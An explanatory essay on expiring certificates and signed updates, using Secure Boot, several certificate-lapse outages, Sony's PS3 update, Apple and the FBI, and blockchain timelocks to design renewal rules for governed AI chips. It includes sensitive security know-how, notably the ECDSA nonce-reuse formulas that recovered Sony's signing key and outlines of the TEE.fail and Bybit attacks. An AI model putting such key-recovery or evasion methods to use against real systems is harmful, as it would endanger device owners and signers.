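According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a PC that missed the replacement certificates would still start normally, run its applications and install ordinary Windows updates, but it could no longer receive fixes for the boot loader or additions to the forbidden list. A November 2026 update to Hicks's *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026* (2025) confirmed that all three certificates had expired and that devices without the replacements still started.

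A PC without renewed certificates becomes less secure over time, because it keeps trusting old software that is later found to be dangerous. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* describes 11 small startup programs that were still validly signed and that attackers could use to bypass Secure Boot. An unrenewed PC can't receive new fixes for flaws like these. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) also warns that later operating systems, firmware or hardware may fail to load on such a PC.

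On a governed chip, this would amount to keeping the last rules in force after expiry, which makes every update voluntary.

### How the replacements reached a billion devices

Microsoft first shipped the new certificates in its updates of 13 May 2025, more than 13 months before the first expiry, but PCs did not apply them automatically. Microsoft then used diagnostic data to group PCs with similar hardware and firmware, and turned on automatic installation one group at a time. Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026) reports that the June 2026 update extended automatic installation to most PCs for which Microsoft had data. Owners could opt out, according to Microsoft's guidance for IT departments.

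A task that ran every 12 hours on each PC made the change in stages. The first step, according to Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates*, was to add the new Windows certificate to the allowed list. The PC later switched to a boot loader signed under that certificate, and the whole process could take several restarts. Both the old and new certificates were meant to stay on the list so that either boot loader would work.

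Microsoft can sign changes to the allowed and forbidden lists with its own key, but replacing that key requires a signature from the PC's manufacturer. Some machines, mostly virtual ones, had no usable manufacturer signature, so the replacement failed. Other PCs needed new firmware first, and Microsoft (2026) acknowledged that manufacturers might never provide it for models they no longer supported.

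Microsoft called its help to organizations an "assist, not a guarantee" in *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) and left final responsibility with the customer. For air-gapped machines, it offered only instructions and data from the wider rollout.

### Failures during renewal

Most of the reported problems came from installing the new certificates, not from the old ones expiring. In July 2026 Microsoft paused the rollout on some models because of firmware faults. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) explains that some firmware overwrote the allowed list instead of adding to it. With the old certificate gone, affected PCs rejected their boot loaders and would not start.

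Disk encryption caused another problem. BitLocker, the Windows encryption system, releases its key only if measurements of the startup process match the expected values. After faulty HP firmware updates in April, some PCs required a recovery key at every start, even after the user entered the right one. HP's advisory covered all its commercial notebooks, desktops and workstations running Windows 11, according to Windows Latest's *HP confirms premium laptops are stuck in BitLocker recovery loops* (2026). The new certificates could also fail to install on these PCs.

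The problem was still unsolved for some customers three months later. *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (Windows Latest, 2026) describes a question session that Microsoft and PC manufacturers held on 15 July. The manager of more than 7,000 HP laptops reported that forcing the new certificates onto a test machine triggered BitLocker recovery every time, even with the latest firmware, and that going back to the previous firmware stopped it. Another administrator had about 700 HP laptops that accepted some of the new certificates but not the one that signs changes to the lists. A third complained that HP had dropped older models from its supported list because their firmware storage was too small.

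Some virtual machines that used Microsoft's Hyper-V software failed for a different reason. Their virtual firmware treated the key as write-protected. Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026) says that the repair had to be installed on both the virtual machine and its host computer.

People with working PCs had no reason to attend the July session, so these complaints show what can go wrong but not how often. Even a low failure rate would matter, because if 1% of a billion devices could not renew, 10 million would still have the old certificates.

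Those machines would still run, so Microsoft could pause the rollout. If its certificates had worked like expiring rulesets, each pause would have forced Microsoft to choose between installing a faulty update and letting the affected PCs shut down when their certificates expired.

### Four lapses that disabled working products

On 7 March 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working around the world because a certificate used to sign part of their PC software had expired. Windows still accepts a signature after the certificate expires if a trusted timestamp shows that it was made before then, but Oculus had left out the timestamp. The expiry also broke the software's normal updater, so when Oculus published a repair about a day later, owners had to download and install it by hand.

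On 6 December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software disabled equipment at mobile operators in several countries at the same time. In Britain, about 32 million people who used O2's network, directly or through other brands, lost mobile data for most of a day. In Japan, SoftBank's network was down for about four and a half hours, until the company restored service by going back to an older version of the software.

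Mozilla let a certificate for signing Firefox add-ons expire on the night of 3 May 2019, US time. Firefox had roughly 250 million monthly users, and those with add-ons lost nearly all of them, including password managers and ad blockers. The browser kept working. Each copy of Firefox rechecked its add-ons every 24 hours, so the failure spread over a day.

Mozilla sent out a first repair in under 12 hours through a channel it normally used for experiments. It issued a new certificate for the same key, which made the existing signatures valid again, so no one had to re-sign thousands of add-ons. Users who had turned off that channel had to wait for a new version of the browser.

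In the last case, a ten-year certificate expired on 9 March 2025. Google's second-generation Chromecasts, which play video from a phone on a television, began to fail along with the Chromecast Audio. Phones checked the certificate and rejected the devices as untrusted. Google had sold more than 100 million Chromecasts of all kinds but did not say how many of these two models were still in use. The devices could still reach Google's servers, so Google began sending them new firmware about four days later. Owners who had tried a factory reset in the meantime could not set up their devices again and had to wait longer for a fix.

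| Case | Did the product stop? | Could a renewal still reach it? | Was there a grace period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot, 2026 | No | Yes, if Windows could start and install updates | No fixed limit on existing functions |
| Oculus Rift, 2018 | Yes | Only by manual download | No |
| Ericsson software, 2018 | Yes, for mobile data or the whole network | Yes, through the operators' engineers | No |
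| Firefox add-ons, 2019 | Add-ons stopped, the browser did not | Yes, through a separate channel or a new version | No, but daily checks spread the failure |
| Chromecast, 2025 | Yes, for most casting | Yes, unless the owner had reset the device | No |

In all four sudden failures, the product worked normally until the last moment, and users had no warning.

### Accidents and refusals

Every company in the table wanted its products to keep working, and Oculus compensated recent users with store credit. The repair times therefore show how quickly an organization can recover from its own mistake when it has the signing key and wants to use it. If A refused to sign a successor to ruleset 1, B and C would have no technical fault to repair, and the shutdown could last as long as the dispute. The European Union's arguments over renewing sanctions are better evidence about that kind of delay.

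The PC manufacturers are the closest example of a party unwilling to renew. Microsoft wanted to renew the certificates on old PCs, but some needed firmware from a manufacturer that had stopped supporting them. Their owners were in much the same position as if the manufacturer had withheld the firmware to extract a concession. A governed chip could face this problem if renewals needed its manufacturer's signature as well as the approvers' and the manufacturer went out of business.

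We also can't estimate a failure rate from five well-known cases, because successful renewals rarely make the news. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free website certificates, has served hundreds of millions of sites, mostly with 90-day certificates that software renews automatically. So frequent renewal can work on a very large scale, at least when the owner wants it and a failure affects only one site.

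### Early renewal and staggered expiry

Let's Encrypt has long advised owners to renew its 90-day certificates after 60 days, which leaves 30 days to notice and repair a failure. The same margin on a ruleset would have left enough time for the first repair in all four sudden lapses, but not for HP's firmware trouble, which lasted more than 90 days. For faults that affect one type of hardware, approvers would need a way to extend the current ruleset on those chips while engineers worked on the new one.

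The drawback of early renewal is that owners can ignore a new ruleset for longer. If each ruleset lasts *T* days and owners renew with *r* days left, a randomly chosen chip has between *r* and *T* days remaining, or (*T* + *r*)/2 on average. With *T* = 90 and *r* = 30, the average delay is 60 days, compared with 45 if owners renew at expiry, and the maximum is 90 days in both cases.

Staggered expiry dates would limit the damage from a renewal failure that nobody noticed in time. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, and their 90-day permissions expire evenly over the 90 days. If renewals failed and each chip ran until its permission lapsed, about 1,100 chips would stop each day. About 4,400 would stop during a four-day repair, whereas all 100,000 could stop if they shared an expiry date. The site should stagger by cluster instead of by chip, because losing a few chips can halt a training run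 that uses thousands.

However, staggered expiry dates could let a state keep looser rules after its rivals had given them up, which a common date would prevent. One compromise is to stagger the operating licences but have the ruleset expire everywhere on the same date. The approvers would then have to sign each new ruleset well before that date, so that owners could install it early and report problems.

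They could also set the expiry on a few chips of each hardware type two weeks earlier than on the rest. If renewal failed on those chips, the others would still have two weeks before theirs expired. This borrows from Microsoft's practice of trying the new certificates on groups of similar PCs, but it tests the expiry as well as the installation. Ericsson's customers ran the same software with the same end date, so no operator's failure came early enough to warn the others.

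### Grace periods

A grace period in which the chip works normally effectively extends the lifetime. An owner trying to avoid ruleset 2 would treat a 90-day lifetime with a 14-day grace period as a 104-day lifetime.

The grace period is useful only if it makes the problem visible without stopping important work. A chip could warn its operator in the last weeks of a ruleset, then run at 90% of its normal speed for the first 14 days after expiry. An honest operator who had missed the warnings would probably notice the slowdown and look for the cause. An evasive owner would gain 12.6 days' worth of full-speed computing, which approvers could offset by shortening the ruleset's lifetime. The slowdown would not help if the approvers were deadlocked, because the operator would already know the cause and be unable to fix it.

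### Recovery from lockdown

Whatever the lifetime, some chips will eventually lock down by mistake, and they need to be able to accept a renewal while locked. The `install` procedure from the previous section would allow this, because it checks the new image's expiry date but not the old one's. The guarantee processor would still need power, a working clock and a way to receive files while the AI chip was stopped.

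The renewal path also must not depend on what has expired, as the Rift's updater did. Microsoft faces a similar risk. Its *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that certificates for the update service itself will expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Supported PCs that have not installed a recent enough update by then will lose access to the service, and someone will have to download the update separately or distribute it with other management tools. A governed chip could avoid this by checking renewals against approver keys that do not expire. But the approvers would then need another way to retire a stolen key, such as a signed update to the table of approvers.

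A PC will also fail to start if it has switched to the new boot loader and its firmware is then reset to factory settings from before the change. The owner has to restore the missing certificate from a USB stick. A governed chip would have the same problem if its approvers had replaced their keys since it left the factory, because after a reset it would trust only the old keys and reject every current ruleset. A reset should therefore not change the current table of approvers or the stored minimum version.

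Going back to older software worked for SoftBank and for the HP test laptop, but owners of governed chips could not count on it. Rollback protection might block the previous ruleset, which would probably have expired anyway. The approvers would have to sign a replacement, so they should prepare and test a simple one in advance.

Devices need to ship with enough storage for future keys. Microsoft is already planning another change of Secure Boot keys, this time to resist quantum computers. Linington's *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot* reports that the change will be optional in a 2027 version of Windows and the default from 2028, and mentions 256 KB of firmware storage. If a governed chip had too little protected memory for its approvers' next keys, no update could add more.

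A USB stick is a reasonable last resort for one PC but not for a data center. At five minutes per chip, restoring 100,000 chips by hand would take more than 8,000 hours of work. The guarantee processors should therefore also accept renewals over the site's management network, which operators use to control machines whose main processors are not running. An air-gapped site could bring in one set of signed files and distribute it to every chip.

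## Deployed systems that limit what an authorized signer can do

Oculus, Ericsson, Mozilla and Google broke their customers' products by accident. In 2010 Sony used a properly signed update to deliberately remove a feature that its customers had paid for, and no technical limit prevented this. Other systems, some older than the Sony case, do limit what the holder of a signing key can do to a device or its user.

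### Sony's PlayStation 3 update

Early PlayStation 3 consoles could run a second operating system, usually Linux, through a feature called Other OS. In January 2010 the hacker George Hotz used it to break through the console's protections. On 28 March Sony announced that update 3.21 would remove Other OS because of security concerns.

Owners could refuse the update, but PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) says that those who did would lose access to PlayStation Network, Sony's online service. CRN's *PlayStation 3 Firmware Upgrade Eliminates "Other Operating System" Option* adds that they couldn't play any game or Blu-ray film that required the new version, and that about 20 million consoles were affected. An owner who accepted the update had no official way to reverse it, because the console would not install firmware older than its current version.

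The US Air Force was then building a supercomputer from more than 1,700 PS3s running Linux. The Air Force could keep them offline on the old firmware, but any console it sent to Sony for repair would come back without Other OS.

A loosening-only ratchet in the console would have preserved Other OS but not access to PlayStation Network, because Sony used its servers to control which consoles could connect. Approvers of AI chips could pressure owners in the same way if they controlled a service that owners needed.

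Owners sued in April 2010. A judge dismissed the case in 2011, and an appeals court revived part of it in 2014, according to Courthouse News. Courthouse News also reports that the parties settled in 2016, but another judge refused final approval, partly because the claims process was too burdensome for buyers. Tassin (2017) reports a revised settlement of $3.75 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved it in June 2018, eight years after the update (*In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*). The settlement came to about 38 cents for each of the ten million PS3s sold in the United States, before legal fees, and did not restore Other OS.

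Hackers were faster. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow revealed that Sony had misused its signing key. Each ECDSA signature needs a new secret random number *x*, and Sony had used the same one repeatedly. For a file with hash *z*, the signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where *d* is the private key and all arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime:

s = (z + r × d) / x

Two signatures with the same *x* also have the same *r*, so anyone can solve for both secrets:

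x = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

d = (s₁ × x − z₁) / r

With Sony's key, owners could sign their own firmware, and some of that firmware restored Other OS. A mistake like this by *k* approvers would let owners remove the rules from every governed chip.

### Apple and the FBI

Sony chose to use its power over customers' devices, but in 2016 the US government tried to force Apple to use similar power. The FBI had recovered an iPhone that belonged to the employer of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone would have erased its data after ten wrong passcodes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that on 16 February a judge ordered Apple to remove the erase function and the limit on guesses. The FBI needed Apple's help because iPhones run only system software that Apple has signed.

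Apple refused, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) asked the court to compel it, arguing that Apple had to obey because it had kept "the technical ability to comply". Apple replied that the government was seeking a dangerous power to make companies undermine their customers' security, as quoted in Good Morning America's *Apple Files to Vacate Court Order in San Bernardino iPhone Case* (2016). In a footnote to its *Reply in Support of the Government's Motion to Compel* (2016), the Department of Justice raised the alternative of Apple handing over its source code and signing key.

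The court never settled the question, because on 28 March the government announced that it had got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case. But the argument from technical ability would also apply to a chipmaker that could sign an update disabling a customer's chips. Promising not to sign one would be a weak defense. The chipmaker would be in a stronger position if its chips rejected the update even with a valid signature.

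### Secrets that an update erases

The IBM 4758 is a secure coprocessor card from the late 1990s that banks used to protect their cryptographic keys. *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998) describes a design meant to keep a program's secrets safe even from someone with physical access to the card. The design also had to protect the program from other companies with legitimate authority to change software on the same card.

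The card's software has four layers: permanent boot code, updatable boot code, an operating system and an application. Different organizations can control the upper layers. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, who worked on the card, explain that the lower layers require more trust, and that IBM tried to justify this trust by keeping those layers simpler and evaluating them more carefully.

Suppose a bank controls the application and a software company controls the operating system. When the bank installs its application, it also records whether it trusts future changes to the operating system always, never, or only when the bank has countersigned them. If the software company then issues an update, the card does the following:

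1. It checks the software company's signature.
2. It looks up the bank's setting and any countersignature.
3. If the bank trusts the update, the card installs it and keeps the application's secrets.
4. If not, the card erases those secrets before the new operating system can read them.

The software company keeps its power over the operating system but can't use it to steal the bank's keys.

A safe update process doesn't make up for a flaw in the program it protects. In 2001 Cambridge researchers Mike Bond and Richard Clayton extracted keys from a 4758 card, without opening it or changing its code, by sending IBM's own banking application a series of valid commands.

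On an AI chip, this mechanism could protect the key that decrypts the owner's model weights. If the approvers imposed a ruleset that could copy those weights, the chip would erase the key before the ruleset started. The owner could restore the model from a backup, but only by exposing it to the new ruleset. The mechanism also wouldn't prevent a ruleset from cutting the compute cap to zero, because that doesn't require reading any secrets.

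### Updates that need the user's passcode

Google later built a similar protection, which it calls insider attack resistance, into the Pixel 2. It prevents people from using a malicious update, even a properly signed one, to get into a lost or stolen phone. Google did this partly to protect its own employees. Device makers had tried to protect signing keys by restricting access to a few people, but the Android Developers Blog (2018) warns that this leaves those people open to coercion.

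A separate security chip in the phone holds a secret needed to decrypt the user's data and releases it only for the correct passcode. Replacing the firmware that checks the passcode also requires the passcode. Google can replace the firmware without it, for example to refurbish a returned phone, but according to the Android Developers Blog, this wipes the secret and makes the data unreadable.

Slides for a conference talk, *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (2019), describe how the Pixel 2 handles ordinary updates. Updating the passcode program in place would erase its secrets, so Google installs a new program beside the old one, and secrets move to the new program when they are next used. The program deliberately has no backup function, because an insider could use one to copy the secrets out.

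If the San Bernardino phone had kept its passcode check on such a chip, Apple could have signed the software the FBI wanted, but installing it would have required the passcode or erased the data.

Requiring the owner's consent would defeat forced rules on an AI chip, because an owner who disliked ruleset 2 would never enter the passcode. Approvers could pressure the owner by letting ruleset 1 expire, but consent would then offer little protection, because refusing would leave the owner with a chip that doesn't work.

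Requiring consent for updates is better suited to chips that only attest and to firmware that protects the owner's secrets without enforcing rules. Even there, someone has to decide whose consent counts. A phone normally has one user, but a cloud company may own an AI chip and rent it to a different customer every week. The customer has the most to lose if an update exposes a model, but the cloud company has to keep the chip patched.

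### Votes under programmable rules

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), released as open-source software in 2019, lets several organizations run a shared service without trusting whoever hosts it. The service runs in protected areas of several machines' processors, which the operators of those machines are not supposed to be able to read or alter. A new version of the code goes through a vote:

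1. A member signs a proposal to trust the new version, which it identifies by a hash.
2. Other members submit signed ballots. A ballot is itself a small program, so a member can make its vote depend on exactly what the proposal contains.
3. After each ballot, a program called the constitution decides whether the proposal has passed, failed or should stay open.
4. If the proposal passes, machines running the new version can join the service. Members can then vote to stop trusting the old version.

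The service records proposals and votes in a ledger. Members can write different voting rules for different changes. In the three-approver example, part of the constitution might read:

```
resolve(proposal, votes):
    needed = 3
    if proposal changes only the cap
       and 10^25 <= proposal.cap <= 10^27:
        needed = 2
    if yes_votes(votes) >= needed:  return ACCEPTED
    return OPEN
```

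This implements the graduated thresholds that Petrie and Aarne suggest.

Members can also vote to replace the constitution, so CCF protects a minority from a majority but doesn't protect owners from a unanimous group.

A chip behind an owner's firewall couldn't take part in the voting, but the approvers could use CCF as a shared signing service. The service would hold one key and sign a ruleset only after a successful vote. Chips would then check only one signature, however elaborate the voting rules were. But anyone who broke into the service could sign whatever they liked. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. The attack requires physical access, which A, B and C would each have to the machines they hosted.

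### Delays that let users leave

A blockchain contract is a program that many computers store and run together, and it often holds its users' money. If developers can replace the program, they or a thief with their keys can take the money. Many contracts therefore have a timelock, which holds an approved upgrade in a public queue for a fixed period so that users who object can withdraw their money before the upgrade takes effect.

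The research group L2BEAT grades rollups partly on this protection. Rollups are networks that process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and post the results to it. The table combines the upgrade rules in L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* with totals from its list of 22 rollups in early November 2026.

| Stage | Limit on unwanted upgrades | Rollups | Value held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No minimum notice | 12 | $3.1 billion |
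| 1 | 7 days to leave, unless a security council approves the upgrade | 6 | $26.2 billion |
| 2 | 30 days to leave, except for bugs that the contracts themselves can detect | 4 | Under $1 million |

A Stage 1 security council needs at least eight members and a 75% threshold. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* cut the minimum time for disputing a false result at this stage from seven days to five. This was partly because Stage 1 already allows councils to upgrade the code instantly, which is a likelier threat.

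Exceptions to this rule are common. Twelve of the 22 rollups on L2BEAT's list have no exit window, and another six have one of three to ten days for ordinary upgrades but none in an emergency. These 18 hold almost all the money. Many projects outside this list also allow instant upgrades. IPTF, a group that works on privacy for institutions using Ethereum, cites a 2025 analysis in which 86% of 129 projects did.

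Arbitrum One normally gives users ten days to leave before a change takes effect, but in April 2026 its Security Council used its emergency power to act without that delay. Hackers had stolen money from a project called KelpDAO and moved some of it to Arbitrum. The council froze about 30,766 ETH, worth over $71 million, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council replaced a contract with a version that could impersonate the hackers' account, moved the funds out of their reach and restored the original code, all in a single operation that the public could see only afterwards. In the replies, supporters of the decision still asked what would stop the council from doing this in a less clear-cut case.

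An emergency power can be much narrower than this. Some rollups let a small group pause the network, and L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* suggests either making the pause expire automatically or letting a minority of the security council lift it. Automatic expiry would also suit chips. Any two of A, B and C could freeze large training runs for a week, but a longer freeze would need all three. The chips would have to limit repeat freezes, because otherwise A and B could impose a new one every week.

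At the other extreme, signers can give up the power to update altogether. Aztec, a privacy-focused rollup, did this in 2026, as The Defiant's *Aztec Reaches L2Beat Stage 2 After Governance Revokes Rollup Contract Ownership* reports. Nobody can now change its contract, and users can leave even if the operators stop cooperating. Aztec then reached Stage 2 in L2BEAT's ratings, but L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025) warns that a team can easily launch a very unsafe Stage 2 project, because the stages measure who has control, not whether the code has bugs.

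### The Compound bug

In 2021, a mandatory delay harmed Compound, a lending service built from blockchain contracts. Compound rewarded users with a token called COMP, then worth about $300. Token holders approved an upgrade to the reward system by 729,781 votes to none (Compound, 2021), and it took effect on 29 September. A bug in the upgrade let some users claim far more COMP than they were due.

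Nobody could switch the rewards off. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that any change would take seven days and that at most 280,000 COMP (about $80 million) was at risk (The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*). The timelock took up only about two of those days, and review and voting took up the rest.

Within hours, a community member proposed disabling the rewards, but canceled the proposal on 6 October because it would have broken other services that relied on Compound. Crypto News Australia's *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug* reports that, in the meantime, someone triggered a function that moved another $68.8 million of COMP into the faulty contract. The repair took effect on 8 October.

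By mid-month, users had returned 163,000 COMP and still held about 200,000 that they should not have received. Another 130,000 could have been wrongly claimed but stayed in the contract. At $300 each, the unreturned tokens were worth about $60 million, and all the tokens exposed to the bug were worth about $148 million. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* points out that Compound had adopted the delay to stop anyone from forcing through malicious code. The faulty upgrade had gone through the same process, and nobody had caught the bug in time.

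### Notice for chip owners

Chip owners would get less from a delay than token holders do. Token holders who withdraw their money from a rollup before an upgrade are not affected by it. Chip owners have no such exit, because a forced ruleset will apply to a governed chip wherever it is, and selling the chip only passes the restriction to the buyer. The delay still gives owners time to respond, as a long ruleset lifetime would, but it also gives those who want to evade a new cap time for one last training run above it.

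A delay is therefore easier to defend for changes that aren't urgent, such as a new reporting duty or a change to the table of approvers. For urgent repairs, designers could borrow the Stage 2 exception and skip the delay only when a chip can verify the fault itself. For example, a guarantee processor's signed log might show that a run had exceeded its cap. But if the flaw made the processor undercount, the log would look normal and the repair would have to wait out the delay.

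The chip also needs to know when the notice period began. Approvers could otherwise sign a ruleset today and date it a month ago.

### Public logs of signed updates

A public log provides a date that the signers can't easily fake, and makes it hard for them to give one device a version that nobody else has seen. Google engineers launched one for website certificates, called Certificate Transparency, in 2013. Apple uses a log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that have handled some AI requests from its customers' devices since 2024. Apple can sign any software it wants, but an iPhone sends data only to a server that proves it is running software listed in the log.

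These logs use a tree of hashes. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root. With a million entries, it takes only 20 neighboring hashes, or 640 bytes, to prove that a particular entry is included. A governed chip could add the following steps to its signature check:

1. The approvers publish the complete ruleset and its signatures in the log.
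2. The log's operator signs and dates the new root.
3. The chip combines the ruleset's hash with the 20 neighboring hashes and checks that the result matches the signed root.
4. If the ruleset requires notice, the chip also checks that the root is old enough.

The operator could still keep a second, secret log for one owner's chips, so the chip should also require signatures from independent witnesses, as the 2015 proposal for witness cosigning recommends.

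Logs could also help states confirm that nobody had issued licences for chips reported as lost. If chips accepted only logged licences, anyone could search the log for the missing chips' IDs. But the log would reveal how many chips each company was running, unless only inspectors could see the IDs.

A log can expose a targeted update only if people can understand the files it lists. An instruction to slow down one company's chips could be hidden in a firmware file among millions of bytes of machine code, so approvers would also have to publish source code that outsiders could compile into exactly the same file. Publishing the source code makes it harder to keep a security flaw private while owners install the fix.

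Public logs suit AI chips better than owner consent or a right to leave, because they don't let an owner refuse a rule and they add little delay. Their main weakness is that they only deter signers who need secrecy. Sony, for example, announced the removal of Other OS on its own blog.

### State attackers

None of these systems has had to resist a state that holds thousands of the devices and can spend years taking them apart, so their record in service doesn't show whether their limits would hold against one. Hobbyists defeated the PS3's protections. In the San Bernardino case, the government got into the phone without Apple's signature less than six weeks after the court order, although that phone lacked the protection Google later described.

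State hackers have attacked blockchain contracts, but only over the internet. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from a wallet belonging to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit required several people to sign each transfer from the wallet. The hackers tampered with the website the signers used so that it showed a routine transfer when they were actually approving a change to the wallet's code. Requiring more signatures might not have helped, since every signer saw the same false information. A delay before code changes took effect could have given someone time to notice.

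States can also remove a limit by law. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new users in Britain its strongest encryption for cloud backups, after the British government reportedly issued a secret order for access. A state with authority over a chipmaker could similarly order it to build its next chip without a limit on signers.
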